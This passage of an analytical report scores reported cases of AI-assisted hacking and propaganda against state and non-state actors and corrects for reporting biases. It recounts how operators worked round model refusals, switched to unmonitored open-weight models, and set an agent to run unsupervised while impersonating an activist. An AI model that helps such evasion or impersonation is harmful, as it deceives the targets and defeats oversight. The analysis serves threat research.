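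How an attacker uses stolen material may be the most reliable sign of a state operator, at least for espionage. Criminals need to turn data into money, so they threaten victims, sell records or use stolen access to reach more victims. The hacktivist published a searchable database. GTG-20006 worked out who supplied the parts of the drone system it had stolen, and used hotel guests' data to choose further targets. Vapor Panda gave its agents a directory exported from a Greek government body's mail server in 2022. The keys in it still worked, and the agents used them to read mailboxes. They then got into the internal network with the help of a key that the operator said came from an email leak in May 2024. A criminal could have bought the same files, but would have had little reason to want the body's mail.

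North Korea is an exception because its state hackers steal cryptocurrency to fund the government, which makes them look much like thieves. For other countries, this evidence arrives late. A spy who keeps a stolen database and a thief who hasn't yet found a buyer look the same for months, so recent thefts should stay "unknown" on the sheet until something happens to the data.

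## Influence operations by individuals, firms and states

By 2026, criminals and lone operators had caught up with states in how much of their hacking they gave to AI. In propaganda, by contrast, people working for governments, or for firms that governments can hire, have been involved from the start and account for most of the elaborate cases. Their production methods have become much more complicated since 2023, but their audiences have mostly stayed small.

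### The first cases

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with voice-cloning software. Kramer had been working for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, but the Phillips campaign said it knew nothing about the call. Federal regulators fined Kramer $6 million, and in 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the state's criminal charges.

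This call is the closest thing to an amateur case in the early record, since AI did for one man what would otherwise have taken a good impressionist. But Kramer was a professional who already knew how to run a mass phone campaign. The call is level 2 on the scale of AI use, but its Breakout category is harder to assign. Within three weeks, regulators had ruled that AI-generated voices in automated calls were illegal. Under a literal reading of the Breakout scale, that ruling is a policy response, which puts the call in Category 6, and Kramer even said he had wanted to provoke such a response. But the regulators were responding to the technique, and nobody was passing on the message, so it is better to leave the call unrated on the Breakout scale.

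OpenAI's first report on propaganda, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024), covers five campaigns, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. States and contractors ran most of them. The operators used the models to write comments and articles, invent names and biographies for fake accounts, translate, and fix simple code. All of these uses are level 2, and OpenAI rated none of the campaigns above Category 2.

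A commercial firm, Stoic, ran the Israeli campaign. *The New York Times* reported that June that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned it for about $2 million, which the ministry denied. According to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia China and Israel*, none of the five campaigns relied on AI-generated material alone. OpenAI's Ben Nimmo said that AI helped with volume and translation but didn't solve the main problem of getting the material in front of people in a credible way.

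### A fake news site before and after AI

The best study of what AI changed for a real propaganda outlet is *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025, *PNAS Nexus*). It examines DCWeekly, a site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023 the site's operators began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from elsewhere, and they left some of their prompts in the published text. That let the researchers compare the site before and after the change.

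The site's daily output more than doubled, and it covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers then showed articles from both periods to 880 American adults. The AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones, even though much of the earlier material was copied from outlets that employ professional writers. The new articles also suited the propagandists' slant better.

The study has no comparison site, so extra money or staff could explain part of the rise in output. The survey measured what people thought of articles that researchers showed them, so it does not show how many people would have found the site. In late 2023, however, DCWeekly carried a false claim that associates of Ukraine's president had bought two yachts for $75 million, and the BBC reported that December that the claim had reached members of the US Congress. But the claim had started as a video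 on an obscure YouTube channel, and it could have taken the same route from fake source to fake news site to politician without a language model.

### China's large staff and small audience

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* described a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who mostly wanted help polishing status reports on a programme the user called "cyber special operations". One report claimed 300 operators in the user's province alone, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The teams said they used thousands of fake accounts. They circulated a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for a living dissident, and the user described operators posing as American immigration officials to frighten another dissident.

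In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later the user returned with a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI searched for the hashtags in the report and found very little. The campaign's most popular YouTube video had four views, and its most popular meme on Pixiv, an art-sharing site, had 108. The operators' own figures also showed little engagement. One unit recorded over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of them (about 0.3%) drew more than 300 shares or comments.

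OpenAI gave this programme no Breakout category, and a low one would have been misleading, because a false accusation sent to a dissident's employer can do harm by reaching one reader. The status reports claimed that some targets had posted less or given up altogether. A forecaster can enter level 2 on the sheet for what OpenAI saw, with a note that the teams said they also ran Chinese open-weight models themselves, where no American company could monitor their use.

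The two Chinese campaigns that OpenAI exposed in June were more ordinary. The people behind the data center posts worked at a technology company, probably on behalf of provincial governments. They also drafted a plan for Facebook that combined lifelike personas, paid advertising and backup accounts in case the platform closed the first ones. The other campaign attacked American tariffs and technology policy. Its cartoons had to show President Trump and could never show Xi Jinping. One of its users called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. The users' vocabulary suggested a link to China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they belonged to.

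OpenAI wrote in the tariff campaign section of its report that this activity was Category One. CyberScoop reported the two ratings as 1 and 2, so the sheet lists the data center posts as "1 or 2".

### Radio, planted articles and a fake think tank

The influence operations that reached larger audiences in 2026 mostly relied on audiences that others had already built. In the Central African Republic, a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station the Wagner mercenary group set up in 2017. The user supplied the topics and the pro-Russian, anti-French talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts. Claude also drew up employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and recommended which staff to keep. It refused a request to name real people as militants, so the user attributed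 the claims to anonymous sources.

Anthropic linked the user to Politology, a successor to Wagner's influence business, and rated the operation Category Four because local news outlets and Telegram channels, as well as the radio station, carried the material. AI saved the operators much staff work, but the station already had listeners.

Other Russian state media workers used Claude as a kind of sub-editor. Their output appeared on Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT, and in one case was broadcast. Anthropic did not assign this case a category and could not tell how much of the outlets' material had passed through Claude. Audience size varied by item, and one matching Telegram post had about 2,000 views.

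Some operations have also tried to get around the audience problem by planting articles in real publications. OpenAI found a user, probably in Russia, whose commentary appeared on African news websites under the name Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a Norwegian-trained academic. Investigators found 53 articles under that byline and no credible evidence that Godsin existed. Another campaign defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina, and got some articles onto regional Argentine news sites. Its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. Both campaigns are at the low end of Category 4.

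The operation behind the International Burke Institute, the fake think tank from August, tried to build its own authority and was less successful. OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked on the institute's website were copied. The operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, and OpenAI placed it at the lower end of Category Three.

Influence operations generally have low reach, but the exception came in October with the Social Research Center, a Latin American institute that Russians secretly controlled. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, reported that OpenAI rated this operation 5. Most campaigns OpenAI has tracked score 1 or 2.

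That 5 resulted from events in Peru and Poland. The operatives said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. A Polish report about it then led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest banning Bandera's supporters from entry, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

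Very little of this work depended on AI, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of it. The operatives also took credit in their reports for events they had nothing to do with, so the independent press report from Peru matters a lot. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI's view that both campaigns in the October report "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

### Influence for hire

The other campaign in that report was Iranian and appeared to OpenAI to be commercial work for an unidentified client. Its operators invented seven journalists and used them to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, mostly small or medium-sized. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, though Johnson notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. OpenAI rated the campaign 4.

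Anthropic traced the largest commercial operation by output, a network of about 70 fake news websites, to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on and shared the stories. Claude wrote some articles and rewrote others from real journalism, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. The coordination between the sites became evident on 11 September 2025, when they published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

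Hardly any real readers noticed, and Anthropic rated the operation Category Two. Anthropic found signs that a customer had a stake in the Congolese conflict but no evidence that a government directed the operation.

An Istanbul technology company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, sold a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. The platform combined voter records, about a thousand fake accounts and a fake news site. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. The company also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. In Kenya, a retail brand marketer used the same template to make batches of 50 tweets praising the energy minister. The Malaysian operation was classified as Category Two and the Kenyan one as Category One.

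Hired firms are hard to fit into a comparison of amateurs with states because their sponsors can change from job to job. Contractors count as state operators while they work for a government, so an agency could be a state operator on one job and a private operator on another the same day, using the same staff and prompts. A politician in office may hire a firm with the ruling party's campaign budget, which doesn't make the firm a state operator. The agency's skill is also weak evidence about the client, who may have neither the ability nor the wish to run such an operation.

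Anthropic tied four of its nine influence cases to governments or their media. If governments also turned out to be paying the French and Turkish firms, the states' share would rise from 44% to 67%, even though the operations themselves had not changed. The sheet needs one row for each client where investigators can tell clients apart, and "paying client, unknown" where they can't.

Amateurs are rare in this record. The best candidate is someone in rural Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts and ran a program called "fake_news_3.py". It produced at least 1,500 invented headlines and 300 false stories supporting the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024, for livestreams aimed at villagers who could not read well. Anthropic found no proof that the party was involved. Videos matching the output appeared on several channels across three platforms, which made this a Category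 Three operation. An operation that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates got the same rating. It used around 300 fake accounts, a cloned human rights organisation and ghost-written testimony for the United Nations.

Three Iranian state institutions also reached Category Three. They used Claude largely for planning, including manuals, target lists and a plan to publish in 20 languages. In the last of the nine cases, people linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition movement, gave a shared AI agent its own memory files so that it could keep producing material without a person directing each session. They also had it impersonate a real activist.

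### How the 2026 cases score

| Case | Sponsor | AI level | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Research Center, Latin America | Government, suspected | 2 | 5 |
| Iranian fake journalists | Paying client, suspected | 2 | 4 |
| Central African radio | Government | 2 | 4 |
| "Manuel Godsin" articles | Unknown | 2 | Low 4 |
| Rudnev campaign, Argentina | Unknown | 2 | Low 4 |
| Rybar, a Russian network | Unknown | 2 | High 3 |
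| Iranian state institutions | Government | 2 | 3 |
| Emirati campaign | Government | 3 | 3 |
| Bangladeshi fake news | None known | 3 | 3 |
| International Burke Institute | Unknown | 2 | Low 3 |
| French firm | Paying client, unknown | 3 | 2 |
| Turkish firm, Malaysia | Paying client, unknown | 3 | 2 |
| MEK-linked campaign | Exiled movement | 4 or 5 | 2 |
| Data center posts | Government, through a company | 2 | 1 or 2 |
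| Tariff cartoons | Government, suspected | 2 | 1 |
| Kenyan tweets | Unknown | 2 | 1 |
| Russian state media staff | Government | 2 | Not rated |
| "Cyber special operations" | Government | 2, possibly higher | Not rated |

All five operations in Category 4 or above were at level 2, and the five at level 3 or above stayed in Category 3 or below. One explanation is that automation is good for making fake accounts and websites, which begin with no audience, while persuading an editor or running a radio station takes people. That seems only partly plausible, because differences between Anthropic's and OpenAI's users and investigators could produce the same pattern. Anthropic reported every operation at level 3 or above, and it often catches operations while people are still building them. Most of the high-reach cases come from OpenAI.

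### Does AI make propaganda more effective?

AI clearly raises output. DCWeekly published more than twice as many articles, and the Bangladeshi operator did alone what would otherwise have needed a small newsroom. The gain is probably smaller for a state that can already put hundreds of people on the job, as with the Chinese teams, because it can produce enough content without AI.

The evidence on quality is more mixed. The person behind Godsin had one article published with the dashes removed, presumably to hide its origin, which left garbled sentences. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the Iranian writers sound authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish them, and that an operation like theirs would have struggled much more a few years ago. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in May that none of the attempts it had seen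 on Gemini had produced breakthrough capabilities for influence campaigns, although it did find a pro-Russian campaign that seemed to be cloning real journalists' voices.

Experiments show that AI can persuade, especially in conversation. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 people debated either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, the odds of the opponent moving towards its side were 81% higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, it had no significant advantage.

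Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 British adults in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. Tailoring the argument to the person made little difference, which is hard to reconcile with the debate result. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a static message from the same model. Methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, but that wouldn't deter a propagandist.

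Most of the operations on the sheet posted comments and articles rather than holding conversations, and larger models seem to add little to the persuasiveness of that kind of writing. In a separate 2025 study of 24 models, Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models were barely more persuasive than much smaller ones when each wrote a single political message. If that holds for newer models, better AI won't make an operation that only posts much more persuasive.

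The participants in these experiments had also agreed to pay attention, whereas a fake account has to attract it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) took this into account in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*. They found that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people were exposed to them. Including the cost of reaching people, they estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. But they judged traditional methods much easier to scale, because few voters will talk politics with a chatbot.

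The best natural experiment on audience size comes from Rybar, the Russian network. One of its users generated seven English-language tweets with a single prompt, and six different accounts on X posted one each. OpenAI found that the most popular tweet had over 150,000 views and the least popular had 57. The accounts that posted them had more than 600,000 followers and 827 followers, respectively. Six tweets are a small sample and their wording differed, but the writing is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

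Low reach in the published cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because the companies often intervene early. Anthropic says it stopped the French network before it could build a real audience, and nobody knows how the sites would have done with another year. The Iranian articles published under invented bylines are the strongest evidence that AI can help with reach as well as output. If better English got them past editors, then AI contributed to the campaign's Category 4 rating, though investigators can't test this by rerunning the campaign without AI.

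The MEK-linked operation came closest to what the experiments tested. Its agent read about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts to learn his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators also analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. They were therefore conversing with people who already trusted the activist, rather than just posting messages. The operation is only Category 2 because the scale measures public spread, and these were private chats with a few dozen people. Anthropic published no evidence on whether any of them changed their minds.

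## Estimating the trend and correcting for what reports miss

Once the hacking and propaganda cases are scored, an analyst can ask whether state or non-state actors reached each level of AI use first, and how long the other group took to follow. The table gives the earliest known activity at or above each level, because attackers whose agents chain several stages together can also have a model write a script. "Non-state" covers everyone who doesn't work for a government, including skilled criminals and commercial firms, so it is much broader than "amateur".

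| Area and level | Earliest non-state activity | Earliest state activity | Lag by activity date | Lag by publication date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, 1 and 2 | December 2022, forum scripts | By February 2024, five groups | Non-state first, by up to 14 months | Non-state first, by 13 months |
| Hacking, 3 | By August 2025, GTG-2002 | July 2025, LAMEHUG | State first, by about a month at most | State first, by a month |
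| Hacking, 4 and 5 | By August 2025, GTG-2002 | September 2025, GTG-1002 | Non-state first, by a few weeks | Non-state first, by three months |
| Hacking, 6 | Possibly exploit_agent, November 2026, sponsor unknown | None known | Open | Open |
| Propaganda, 1 and 2 | January 2024, New Hampshire call | September 2023, DCWeekly | State first, by four months | Non-state first, by a year or more |
| Propaganda, 3 | By March 2025, a commercial network | By August 2026, Emirati campaign | Non-state first, by up to 17 months | Non-state first, by 18 months |
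| Propaganda, 4 and 5 | By August 2026, MEK-linked campaign | None known | Open | Open |

The first row relies on forum posts, which the sheet leaves out because nobody tied them to an operation. In January 2023 the security company Check Point reported that people on a hacking forum were sharing scripts they said they had made with ChatGPT. One had posted in December 2022, within weeks of the chatbot's release. Anyone who relied only on AI companies' threat reports would get the opposite order, because those reports began with state groups in February 2024 and the earliest novice on the sheet appears 18 months later, in Anthropic's report of August 2025.

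Using publication dates also lengthens the lag at levels 4 and 5 in hacking, because Anthropic took about two months to publish its findings on GTG-1002. In propaganda, it reverses one result, because DCWeekly started using a model four months before the New Hampshire call but the study that measured the effect didn't come out until 2025.

The level 3 result in propaganda depends on whether DCWeekly's rewriting ran automatically, as the prompts left in its articles suggest. If it did, a state-linked site reached level 3 about 18 months before the commercial network in that row. That network, which Anthropic described in its first threat report, had Claude decide when fake accounts should like or share posts.

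When the lag is only a month, small errors in dates can reverse the apparent order of events. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) dates the release of ARTEX to July 2026, while Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026) dates it to August. The start dates of operations are even less certain, because investigators usually know when they noticed an operation but can only estimate when it began.

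In hacking, the table fits the levelling picture best. Non-state actors led by as much as 14 months at the simplest levels, but since mid-2025 the group that came first has varied from row to row, and the lag has been too short to trust. ARTEX spread about as quickly. The FBI dates its malicious use to at least August 2026 and says that attacks on South Korean financial institutions, which exposed data on about 67,000 people, were financially motivated. Two Chinese groups were using it by October.

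But the table compares the fastest member of each group. The operator of GTG-2002 was probably skilled, so the one-month lag is between skilled criminals and states. The lone hacktivist of spring 2026 reached the same level six to eight months after GTG-1002, or ten months later going by publication dates. If the hacktivist was a novice, this gives some support to the idea that techniques spread from states to individuals.

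The propaganda rows don't fit any of the three pictures well. States or their allies probably started first, and they still run some of the operations with the widest reach, but commercial firms and an exiled movement have automated more. There is little support for the idea that amateurs lead, since a professional was behind even the New Hampshire call.

### The states' share of cases

The first appearance of each kind of attacker doesn't measure how common that kind is. Governments were behind three of the five 2025 operations in the tables of scored hacking cases (60%), or four (80%) if the one with an unknown sponsor was also a state's. They were behind four of the 14 operations from 2026 (29%), or eight (57%) if all four unknown sponsors were states.

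The two ranges don't overlap, which suggests that states' share of AI-enabled hacking fell. But the 2025 figure is based on only five cases, so reclassifying one would move it by 20 points. The 2026 range for propaganda is too wide to be much use. Governments were behind eight of the 18 scored operations (44%), but the figure would be 89% if every unidentified client and sponsor turned out to be a government.

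### What distorts the record

An AI company can see misuse only of its own models. The FBI reports that attackers mostly run ARTEX on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash family, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would see that activity. Investigators on the victims' side also keep finding models that none of the main publishers makes. LAMEHUG used Qwen, the PaperCut agents used DeepSeek, and Vapor Panda mostly used DeepSeek too. By early November researchers had found over 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, some of which probably belong to legitimate testers. A column on the sheet for the model used would show whether the activity is moving to models these companies can't monitor.

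AI companies also lose sight of propaganda operations once they reach an audience. Anthropic says its visibility ends once a campaign is live. OpenAI found almost no engagement with the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, but the user wrote in a status report that platforms had removed nearly 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, so OpenAI was probably looking at what was left. When operators count far more posts than investigators can find, the reach recorded on the sheet may be too low, although operators also exaggerate to their bosses.

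Companies also choose which cases to publish, so case studies are good evidence of what attackers can do but poor evidence of how often they do it. Anthropic writes that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse", and its study of banned accounts supports that. Only 6.5% of those accounts used Claude for lateral movement, compared with at least two of the six cyber groups in the September report. Some of the difference may be real change, because the report covers a later period.

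The apparent trend can also change because publishers' sense of what is notable changes. A state campaign run by AI agents was news in 2025. By September 2026 the more surprising story was an individual who could do the same, and Anthropic's report opens its list of trends with the claim that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers. If a publisher's featured cases shift towards individuals while the mix of accounts it bans stays the same, the shift mostly reflects which cases it chose to feature.

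Investigators probably look harder for states than for anyone else, as Microsoft and OpenAI seem to have done in 2024. Anthropic found the Russian operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from a project that investigates the Wagner group. Few outside organisations track unknown amateurs this way. So the sheet should record how each investigation began. If states are much more common among cases that started with a tip than among cases that automated tools flagged, the search has raised their share of reported cases.

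This bias has probably weakened as publishers such as Google have widened their coverage to include criminals. That alone would lower the recorded share of state cases, and it may explain much of the fall from 60% to 29%.

Capable states may also drop out of AI companies' reports by running open-weight models privately. Jacob Klein of Anthropic said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that some actors had moved to open-source models after safeguards or bans caused too much friction. In Mali, a consultant for the security authorities used Claude to build a surveillance system, which the government then ran locally on other models. One sign of this switch is a refused request followed by evidence that the work went ahead, as in the Takaichi campaign. Another is a known group that disappears from the reports while its victims keep turning up.

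This lowers the states' share only if they leave faster than everyone else, which isn't clear because criminals are moving too. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's NCSC attributes attackers' lower costs largely to hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". States have more reason to want privacy and can afford the hardware, but Vapor Panda still used at least one commercial model.

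Reporting delays make recent months look quiet, and they differ by publisher. Google Threat Intelligence Group published its findings for the last quarter of 2025 on 12 February 2026, six weeks to four and a half months after the activity. Anthropic's delay in its September report was up to nine months. CrowdStrike described Vapor Panda's 11-day campaign within days of its end. The sheet therefore has two Chinese groups from fast publishers for autumn 2026 and nothing yet from Anthropic. This temporarily raises the states' share.

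Quiet espionage takes longer to discover. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that attackers using BRICKSTORM, a hidden backdoor, stayed in networks for nearly 400 days. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intrusion they can't reconstruct how it began. If a state used AI to break in this autumn, the intrusion could appear on the sheet in late 2027 with no mention of AI.

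The 832-account study may undercount its last month. Guru and colleagues gave Verizon 11 months of data for its annual breach report, then extended the data to 12 months for their own study. The security blogger jcmunera (2026) gives Verizon's count as 793 threat actors. If that figure counts the same thing as the 832 accounts, the last month added only 39, compared with an average of 72 in the earlier months. It seems more likely that investigators hadn't finished with the newest accounts than that misuse fell.

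To correct for delay, an analyst can save a dated copy of the sheet each quarter and see how much the count for an old quarter grows afterwards. If a typical quarter has 10 cases after three months and eventually reaches 20, the analyst should roughly double the newest quarter's count. If there are enough cases, the analyst should calculate this correction separately for each publisher.

Skill has become a weaker clue to who is behind an attack, so more cases should end up with an unknown sponsor. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) describes the country's first five confirmed attacks by AI agents, and nobody knows who was behind any of them. Adding these five to the 14 hacking cases from 2026 would widen the range for states' share from 29–57% to 21–68%.

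Finally, companies gain from looking vigilant, and a headline that claims more than its figures support is a sign of this bias. Government agencies can overstate too, even with nothing to sell. The FBI alert says the ConnectWise compromise "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants", but Microsoft's figure was for tenants that the attackers reached, mostly with failed logins. Statements that go against a publisher's interest deserve more trust, such as Klein's admission that banning an account doesn't necessarily end the operation.

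### Correcting for better detection

The share of accounts rated medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first half of Guru and colleagues' study to 56.1% in the second, and they acknowledged that better detection might explain some of the rise. A forecaster can calculate how much detection would have to improve to explain all of it.

Suppose there are H higher-risk accounts and L other accounts in the world. The study captures a fraction h of the first group and a fraction l of the second. "Captures" here means that Anthropic found the account, banned it and had enough detail to classify it. The study then contains hH higher-risk accounts and lL others, and dividing one by the other gives the odds:

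> observed odds = (H ÷ L) × (h ÷ l) = true odds × ratio of detection rates

In the first half the observed odds were 0.335 ÷ 0.665, or 0.50. In the second half they were 0.561 ÷ 0.439, or 1.28. If the true odds stayed the same, the ratio of detection rates must have risen by a factor of 1.28 ÷ 0.50, or about 2.5.

For example, suppose 335 of 1,000 accounts are higher-risk and the study captures 20% of each group. It will contain 67 higher-risk accounts and 133 others, so 33.5% are higher-risk. To reach 56.1% with the same 1,000 accounts, it would have to capture about 51% of the higher-risk group and still 20% of the rest.

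Detection that improves by the same proportion for all accounts cannot explain the trend, because h and l rise together and their ratio stays the same. Neither can a constant bias towards alarming accounts, since it affects both halves equally. If Anthropic was already catching more than about 40% of higher-risk accounts in the first half, that rate could not have risen 2.5-fold, because it would exceed 100%. Changes in detection could then account for the whole trend only if Anthropic had also become worse at catching the other accounts.

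There are reasons to think the ratio did improve. Anthropic investigated GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 during the study period, and its staff must have learned from those cases what hands-on intrusion with an agent looks like. The ARiES scores also draw partly on Anthropic's own classifiers, so better classifiers could have raised the score of an account that investigators would have caught anyway. The formula doesn't cover this second effect. If many accounts scored just below the medium-risk threshold, a small upward drift would have moved many of them over it.

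The median account used 16 techniques in both halves, which is the main evidence against a large improvement in what investigators could see. If they had started to see much more of each account's activity, they would probably have recorded more techniques. The shift towards work inside networks isn't independent evidence of a real change, because catching more high-risk accounts would shift the mix in the same direction. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the 22.6-point difference, since random variation would typically move it by three or four points if the accounts were split evenly between the two halves.

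A partial correction is more realistic than choosing between all and nothing:

| Improvement in relative detection | Second-half share after correction |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| 1.25-fold | 51% |
| 1.5-fold | 46% |
| 2-fold | 39% |
| 2.5-fold | 34% |

A 2.5-fold improvement in detection within about six months seems unlikely, though nobody outside Anthropic can rule it out. A reasonable guess is 1.25-fold to 1.5-fold, which leaves a real rise from about a third of accounts to about half. Anthropic could narrow this down by running its current detection tools on a sample of accounts from early 2025 and publishing how many more higher-risk accounts they catch.

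The same formula gives much weaker support for a real fall in the states' share of hacking cases. Counting unknown sponsors as non-state, the odds that a case was state-sponsored fell from 3:2 in 2025 to 4:10 in 2026. To explain this with no real change, publishers would have to have become 3.75 times better at finding and reporting non-state cases relative to state ones. That is plausible, because publishers began with state groups and only later looked widely for criminals. With so few cases, chance could also explain much of the fall. So the sheet gives decent evidence that banned accounts were becoming more dangerous, but weak evidence about whether states or others are responsible.

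### Checking against victims and criminals

Incident responders see break-ins whether or not an AI company noticed them. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) is based on over 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Google Cloud's summary says attackers abuse AI inside networks they have broken into, but the company does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. Most successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures.

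Mandiant's finding covers most of the period of Anthropic's study, and the two are compatible. Anthropic measured how dangerous its misusers were, while Mandiant looked at breaches of every kind. AI misusers can become much more dangerous while AI still plays a small part in breaches overall. Mandiant may also undercount AI use, since responders rarely see the attackers' conversations with a model.

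Verizon's 2026 breach report is only partly independent of Anthropic's data, because its analysis of how attackers use AI comes from accounts Anthropic banned. A forecaster who cites Verizon and Anthropic as two sources agreeing about AI use is counting one dataset twice. Verizon's figure on how attackers get in is separate evidence. *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (Verizon, 2026) reports that software flaws were the way in for 31% of breaches, overtaking stolen credentials for the first time. Verizon connects this with AI cutting the time attackers need from months to hours. The 31% figure fits a rise in automated attacks, but it would also rise if companies were slower to fix a growing number of flaws, and it doesn't show who the attackers were.

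Evidence from the victims' side shows a clearer change by autumn 2026. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported on 3 November that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, Britain's NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements can be reconciled, since the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses in these attacks was new. Italy's national response team saw agents break into large numbers of systems within hours, according to The Hacker News. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, calls ARTEX one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks.

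Four agencies in four countries are better evidence than one, though they read the same company research and watch the same few tools. Their data also over-represent attacks that are easy to detect. Martin reports the NCSC's view that the current frameworks are noisy, so victims will report them more often than a quiet intrusion by a careful spy. Four of the five attacks in the Swiss figures succeeded, but the victims came forward voluntarily, and an organisation that blocked an agent may never have known or bothered to report it. An 80% success rate is therefore far too high an estimate for agents in general.

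Classified intelligence might reveal state operations that public reports miss. The NCSC used it, along with industry and academic material, for its assessment *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), so the agency should be better placed than any company to notice these operations. Outsiders can't check the underlying cases, though.

Researchers who study criminal forums see people whom AI companies and victims would miss, including those who tried AI and gave up. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) examined large collections of cybercrime underground material up to the end of 2025. It found that AI was mostly replacing copied code, error checking and cheat sheets, largely for people who were already skilled. Low-skill actors got little out of AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts.

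*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) found a similar limit in fraud discussions on Dread, a dark-web forum. It divides fraud into six stages, from acquiring tools and knowledge to extracting the money. The two stages where the fraud happens, execution and extraction, contained only eight mentions of AI among more than 1,000 events. The first mentions in these stages came 18 and 27 months after ChatGPT's release. Talk is an imperfect measure of use, however, because people may stop mentioning a tool once everyone uses it. In the stage where people discuss AI most, posts about it get no more attention than other posts, which suggests that it has become routine.

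These findings seem to conflict with Anthropic's statement that more low- and mid-skill actors were using Claude in live operations by early 2026. Both could be right, because Anthropic sees only those who persisted with AI, while the forums include the many who didn't. The finding that novices in 2025 preferred ready-made scripts to writing their own code with a model's help may matter more for 2027, because ARTEX is a finished tool. The FBI says it enables people with minimal technical expertise to run complex operations against many targets at once, but the public cases still don't establish how many of its users are novices.

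## Choosing leading indicators

Some threat reports appear many months after the activity they describe, so a forecaster who relies on them alone learns of changes late. A leading indicator is something measurable that changes before the outcome being forecast. Here the outcome is what publishers will report about amateurs and states in 2027. Given the delay, even a measure that rises at the same time as misuse can give useful warning of the reports.

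### Four tests

A good leading indicator changes before misuse does, early enough for someone to act on it. Someone also has to measure it repeatedly in the same way, because a single result can't show a trend. It should be hard for security companies, AI developers or attackers to push the number up or down while misuse stays the same. It should also raise few false alarms, which a forecaster can check by counting how often it jumped in the past and nothing followed.

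The number of published exploits fails two of these tests. VulnCheck (2026), a security company that tracks which software flaws attackers use, found more than 14,400 exploits for flaws given identifiers in 2025, and its same-year coverage had grown by 16.5%. Much of that growth was AI-generated code, some of which didn't work. Anyone with a chatbot can raise this number, and most of the exploits they add will never cause harm.

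### Model ability

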